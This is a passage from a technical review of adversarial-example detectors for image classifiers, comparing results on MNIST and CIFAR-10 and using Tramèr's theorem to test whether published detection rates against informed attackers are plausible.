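| 1 (smallest) | 95% | 89% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 81% |
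| 2 | 100% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| 4 (largest) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Accuracy fell on both datasets as the attacks got smaller, and it never differed by more than 6 points between the datasets at the same step in attack size. The paper does not give the units of these steps, so the same step may not mean the same perturbation on both datasets. Still, attack size affected accuracy more than the choice of dataset did.

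The results don't show that saliency made detection work. The team did not test the same detector without the saliency maps, and an earlier version that used only the classifier's first-layer features already caught 99.0% of adversarial examples. The detector was also trained on attacked images, unlike the five detectors that account for most of the gap in the review.

Occlusion gives a more direct test of how a prediction depends on parts of the image. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a dark square across CIFAR-10 images and recorded the class probabilities at each position. Their detector averages the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

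$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the square at position $i$, and $n$ is the number of positions. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes have an entropy of 0.08, while 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1. If the model gives the first pair of probabilities with the square at one position and the second pair with it at another, the average entropy over the two positions is 0.54. This is above the default threshold of 0.1, so the detector flags the image.

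The table gives results for a 7×7 square. The false positive rates follow from the paper's precision and detection figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The last two columns show the detector's accuracy when used with two versions of ResNet-18, one 96% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the other 80.8%. The first two columns of results are for the 96% version.

| Attack | Detection rate | Implied false positive rate | Detector accuracy, better classifier | Detector accuracy, weaker classifier |
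|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96% | 78% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90% | 73.5% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% | 65% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76% | 62% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% | 52% |

Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack, so these figures are optimistic. The ranking of attacks by ease of detection is more informative. DeepFool was one of the easiest to detect, although its Grad-CAM maps barely moved in the 2024 study. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so covering part of the image can easily change the answer again. BIM and PGD usually produce more confident wrong answers, which are less likely to change under occlusion, much as with feature squeezing.

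The last two columns show that classifier quality also matters. With the same images and type of network, the better classifier raised the detector's accuracy by 10 to 21 points. A weaker classifier is often unsure about clean images too, which makes them harder to tell apart from attacked ones. The review's classifier was also less accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which may have widened the gap for detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence. But this study has no MNIST results, so it can't show by how much.

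*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called ConceptLens, which gives a separate model the image and a sentence naming the class that the classifier predicted. This model was trained on millions of captioned pictures. The detector measures how well the image and sentence match, the probability the model assigns to the class name in the sentence, and which parts of the image the model links to that name. The last measurement comes from the attention layers of a transformer, which is an exception to the usual meaning of "attention".

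On CIFAR-10, ConceptLens caught every FGSM example and 93% of PGD examples, both with a budget of 8 levels, but only 66% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 52.5% of DeepFool examples. False positive rates were at most 1.5%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the highlighted regions changed in only a few places.

The claim about small shifts predicts this pattern, since attacks that barely move the map are harder to catch. But these attacks also make the smallest perturbations. Chang and colleagues do not report how well the maps work without the other two measurements, and the maps describe a different model from the one under attack. DeepFool examples are not hard for every detector. In the same test, the DNN-GP detector, which learns to compress and rebuild images from the full training set, caught 99.8% of them with 4% false alarms.

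### Separating the shift from the size of the perturbation

A smaller perturbation can change the map less and leave fewer traces for a detector to find. Smaller map changes can therefore be correlated with missed detections even if the map plays no part in detection. The table uses 200 invented adversarial examples to show how this could happen.

| | Map barely moved | Map moved a lot |
|---|---|---|
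| Small perturbation | 80 images, 30% detected | 20 images, 30% detected |
| Large perturbation | 20 images, 80% detected | 80 images, 80% detected |
| All images | 40% detected | 70% detected |

Overall, the detector catches far more of the images whose maps moved a lot. But among perturbations of the same size, how far the map moved makes no difference to detection. The example images in the review are not enough to tell whether this is the case or the map has a real effect.

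One way to quantify the shift between two Grad-CAM maps is to scale each map so that its cells add up to 1, sum the absolute differences between the maps, and halve the total. The result is the share of the highlighting that has moved. This share is 79% for the earlier "cat" and "dog" maps, even though their feature maps are identical. The measurement should therefore use maps for the original class on both images, with the change from the old predicted class to the new one reported separately.

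The study could then proceed as follows:

1. Train networks of the same design on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attack them, and record the shift, the perturbation size and the margin of the wrong answer for every successful example.
2. Add random noise of the same L2 size to each clean image and measure that shift too, to see how much the map moves without an attack.
3. Repeat the measurement with random weights in the network. If the shift is about the same, the map is following the image and not what the network has learned.
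4. Compare detection rates for small and large shifts among examples with similar perturbation sizes and margins, using the same false positive rate throughout.
5. Make two adversarial versions of each image with the same perturbation size, wrong class and margin, one designed to keep the map in place and the other to move it.

The last step is the most informative because it changes the map on purpose. It should be feasible, since a map can change while the prediction barely changes. Suppose a class score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then falls at the same rate. Moving the pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 leaves the score the same but reverses its slope, and therefore the pixel's saliency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attacks that use this property of ReLU networks to change saliency and Grad-CAM maps substantially while nearly preserving the prediction.

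If the explanation is right, detectors should miss more of the versions whose maps do not shift, and shifts should be smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Matching examples by both shift and perturbation size should then close much of the remaining gap. If detection rates are the same for both versions, the map only reflects other properties of the attack. NSS and MagNet would again be useful controls, because any difference in their detection rates would have to come from the perturbations.

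## Whether detection on MNIST holds against informed attackers

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attacks designed without the detector in mind. Many detectors that caught such attacks on MNIST later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector. A high detection rate on MNIST therefore doesn't mean that a detector would stop an attacker who knows about the detector.

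Adaptive tests can only prove that a detector fails, because a stronger attack may always turn up later. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) showed how to check a detector's results without attacking it. Given a detector that withstands every attack within a budget of ε, anyone can build a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. The classifier is too slow to use, but researchers can compare its implied robustness with that of the best known classifiers. If it is far more robust than any of them, the detector's results are probably wrong.

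### Scoring a system that can reject images

Treat the classifier and its detector as one function $f$, which returns either a class or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that it rejects the input. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the robust risk with detection is the probability that

$$f(x) \ne y \quad\text{or}\quad f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

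Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which the system does not fail. The system fails on an image if it mislabels or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts and mislabels any altered version within the budget. Rejecting an altered version is not a failure. A detector that flags everything scores 0% because it rejects every clean image.

Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr estimates it by subtracting three rates from 100%: the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. If these rates are 20%, 5% and 1%, robust accuracy with detection is at least 74%. It may be higher, because the same image can count towards more than one rate.

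### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier, $g$, handles an input $x'$ as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $x'$. If $f$ accepts it, return that label.
2. If $f$ rejects it, search for an input within ε/2 of $x'$ that $f$ accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose $f$ is robust on an image $x$ at budget ε, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε/2 to $x'$. None of the three steps can then produce a wrong label:

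- In step 1, $f$ would have to accept and mislabel $x'$. This is impossible because $x'$ is within ε of $x$.
- In step 2, $f$ would have to accept and mislabel some $x''$ within ε/2 of $x'$. By the triangle inequality, $d(x, x'') \le d(x, x') + d(x', x'') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$, so this is impossible too.
- In step 3, $f$ would have to reject everything within ε/2 of $x'$. That region includes the clean image $x$, which $f$ accepts.

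So $g$ is robust at ε/2 on every image where $f$ is robust at ε. $g$ is also at least as accurate as $f$ on clean images.

For example, suppose a clean cat image is at 0 on a line and the detector is robust up to a distance of 4. It labels each input between −4 and 4 "cat" or rejects it. If an attacker moves the image to 2 and the detector rejects it, $g$ searches from 0 to 4. It will find at least one accepted input, the clean image at 0, and every accepted input in that range is labeled "cat". If the attacker moves the image to 3, $g$ searches from 1 to 5 and might find an accepted "dog" at 5. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

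The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that flags any input if another input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose the classifier labels everything within ε/2 of a clean image as a cat, and an attacker moves the image by up to ε to get the label "dog". The midpoint between the two images is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it as a cat and the detector flags the attacked image.

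This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy. The margin-based detector of Zhang and colleagues runs a similar search but over the full budget, which causes more false alarms.

### Published results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. The table shows the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. LID, KD+BU, NIC and Mahalanobis were described earlier, and the other detectors are each labeled with the first author of the paper that introduced them. All the detector figures are lower bounds.

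| Dataset | Detector | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | LID | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | KD+BU | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
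| CIFAR-10 | NIC | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

All three MNIST results imply classifiers more robust than the best known ones. If LID really had a robust accuracy of 99% at an L2 budget of 4.2, a slow classifier could reach 99% at a budget of 2.1, where the best known classifier reached 72%.

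Raghuram's MNIST result is even less plausible. On average, the closest MNIST image with a different label is much less than 8.9 away, so an attacker could often turn a 4 into a genuine 9 from the dataset, and flagging that 9 would be a false alarm. Raghuram's team used adaptive attacks, but these must have been far from the strongest possible.

On CIFAR-10, Miller's result implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30%. Roth's is the only CIFAR-10 result in the table that passes the test, since it implies 66% robust accuracy at 4 levels and the best classifier had 79%. Passing doesn't prove the result correct, because a detector can be much less robust than the theorem allows.

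According to Tramèr, the figures are inflated mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as evidence of robustness against all attacks.

### The comparison with classifiers in 2026

Classifiers have become more robust since 2022, so some of the results could now be more believable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The best of the ranking's 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8 levels classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

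Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so none of the classifiers in the ranking should exceed 75.28% at 10 or 13 levels either. The Mahalanobis result would require a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10 levels, and Li's would require 80% at 13, so both are beyond the best classifiers. NIC's result would require 96% at 2 levels, but no classifier in the ranking gets more than 95.3% right even on clean images.

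Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers against L2 attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The best had 77.1% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Miller's result needs almost the same accuracy at nearly three times that budget. However, 17 of the classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. The best classifier at a small budget may not be the best at a larger one, so the 2022 figure of 30% at a budget of 1.45 may be too low.

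*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports L∞ results for both datasets, measured as accuracy under AutoAttack and as certified accuracy, the share of images for which a program proves that no attack within the budget can cause a wrong label. The table shows the highest figures in the paper. The AutoAttack figures are all for the same seven-layer design.

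| Dataset | L∞ budget | Budget in brightness levels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2 | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 40.4% | 42.5% |

These figures make Grosse's MNIST result look less extreme than it did in 2022. The result requires a classifier with 98% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25, and the results at 0.1 and 0.3 suggest that the best available accuracy at that size is between 94.6% and 99.0%.

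### What robust classifiers imply for the gap

With the same seven-layer design, robust accuracy is 94.6% on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 76.5 levels, but 42.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. Bunzel reports 75.28% for a much larger CIFAR-10 network, which is still well below the MNIST figure even though the budget is about a tenth as large. A detector can therefore credibly reach a higher robust accuracy on MNIST.

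The difference remains at similar L2 budgets. In Tramèr's table, the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 72% on MNIST at a budget of 2.1 and 10% on CIFAR-10 at 2.0. A detector for attacks of about size 4 could therefore credibly have a robust accuracy of about 72% on MNIST, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure may again be too low, since Tramèr may not have used the best classifier at that budget.

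By the reverse theorem, detection on MNIST can hold against an informed attacker. One such detector would use the MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 94.0% at 0.3, and flag any input for which the program can't prove that every other input within 0.3 gets the same label. By the midpoint argument, this detector is robust on at least 94.0% of test images against any attack up to 0.6, even if the attacker knows how it works. It would wrongly reject or mislabel at most 6% of clean images. The detector would be slow because each proof can take a long time.

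On CIFAR-10, the same method with the best certified network gives a guarantee for only 40.4% of images, against attacks of up to 16 levels. It could reject or mislabel almost 60% of clean images, too many for practical use. For L2 attacks, *LipNeXt* (2026) lists a highest certified accuracy of 49.0% at a budget of about 0.42. The method would turn that network into a detector for attacks of up to about 0.85.

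Practical detectors with provable guarantees have come close to these limits. Tramèr compares a CIFAR-10 classifier that has a certified accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4 levels with a separately developed detector that has 37% against perturbations of up to 8. When the perturbation limits are doubled to 8 levels for the classifier and 16 for the detector, the accuracies are 33% and 32%.

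Better classifiers could narrow the gap but might not close it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people give only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images their original label, because about 10% no longer fit it. A detector that scored well above 90% at 16 levels would therefore imply a classifier that matches the original labels at 8 levels more often than people do.

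### A test with informed attackers on both datasets

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues tested a practical version of the reverse theorem in *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023). They trained a classifier on attacked images and rejected any input whose label a standard attack could change within a quarter of the budget. They then attacked the whole system, taking the rejection rule into account.

The table shows robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Rejectron and TLDR also use the unlabelled test images, including the attacked ones, to prepare their defence. TLDR is the team's own method.

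| System | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 89.7% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with rejection, main test | 96.8% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training with rejection, separate test | 97.3% | 45.8% |
| Rejectron | 72.1% | 14.5% |
| TLDR | 97.2% | 73.9% |

Adding rejection to adversarial training raised robust accuracy on MNIST by at least 7 points in both tests. On CIFAR-10, the gain was almost 19 points in the main test but only 1 point in the separate test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If both tests used comparable networks, the lower figure is safer to rely on, because an attack can only show that a system is weaker than it seemed.

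In the separate test, robust accuracy on MNIST was 98.0% under AutoAttack, which ignores rejection, and 97.3% under the attack that accounted for it. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.2% to 45.8%. For this system, testing only with attacks that ignore rejection would have given a nearly accurate estimate of robustness on MNIST but a large overestimate on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST results are believable by Tramèr's test, since they need a classifier with about 97% robust accuracy at 0.15. Palumbo and colleagues also compared TLDR's 73.9% on CIFAR-10 with the 79% limit from 2022. This comparison is only a rough check, because the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a defence that learns from the test images. A stronger attack could still lower any of these figures.

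The detectors that did well on MNIST in earlier sections mostly protected ordinary classifiers. Palumbo and colleagues started from a classifier that was already robust, so their results don't show that the earlier detectors would also withstand an informed attacker.

### Limits of the argument

Because the search in step 2 is slow, surprisingly good detection results could still be correct if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr considers this unlikely because the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but it does much worse on new ones.

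Later work suggests that computation matters too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. But that estimate is for training, whereas Tramèr's construction uses its extra computation when it classifies an image.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss proved under cryptographic assumptions that extra computation after an input arrives can improve robustness. Their example is an artificial task in which a question can have many valid answers, so we can infer little from it about labelling photographs. They also cite a 2022 study in which Croce and colleagues examined defences that do extra computation on each input. None was more robust under adaptive attack than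 an ordinary fixed defence.

The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. So it covers the L∞ and L2 budgets in this comparison, but not sticker-like patch attacks when their size is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they change.

The definition of success also favors detectors, because it doesn't penalize them for rejecting an image that has barely changed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a penalty for each rejection that depends on the size of the perturbation. A system that rejects photographs with harmless changes would then score worse than it does under Tramèr's definition.

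The theorem also places no limit on how well a detector can do against a fixed list of attacks. Catching every FGSM example on CIFAR-10 wouldn't imply that a robust classifier exists, because the detector might still miss other perturbations of the same size. The theorem therefore can't explain why feature squeezing caught nearly all examples from a strong PGD attack on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10. Those attacks were made without knowledge of the detector, so the difference must come from the images, the classifiers and the perturbations.
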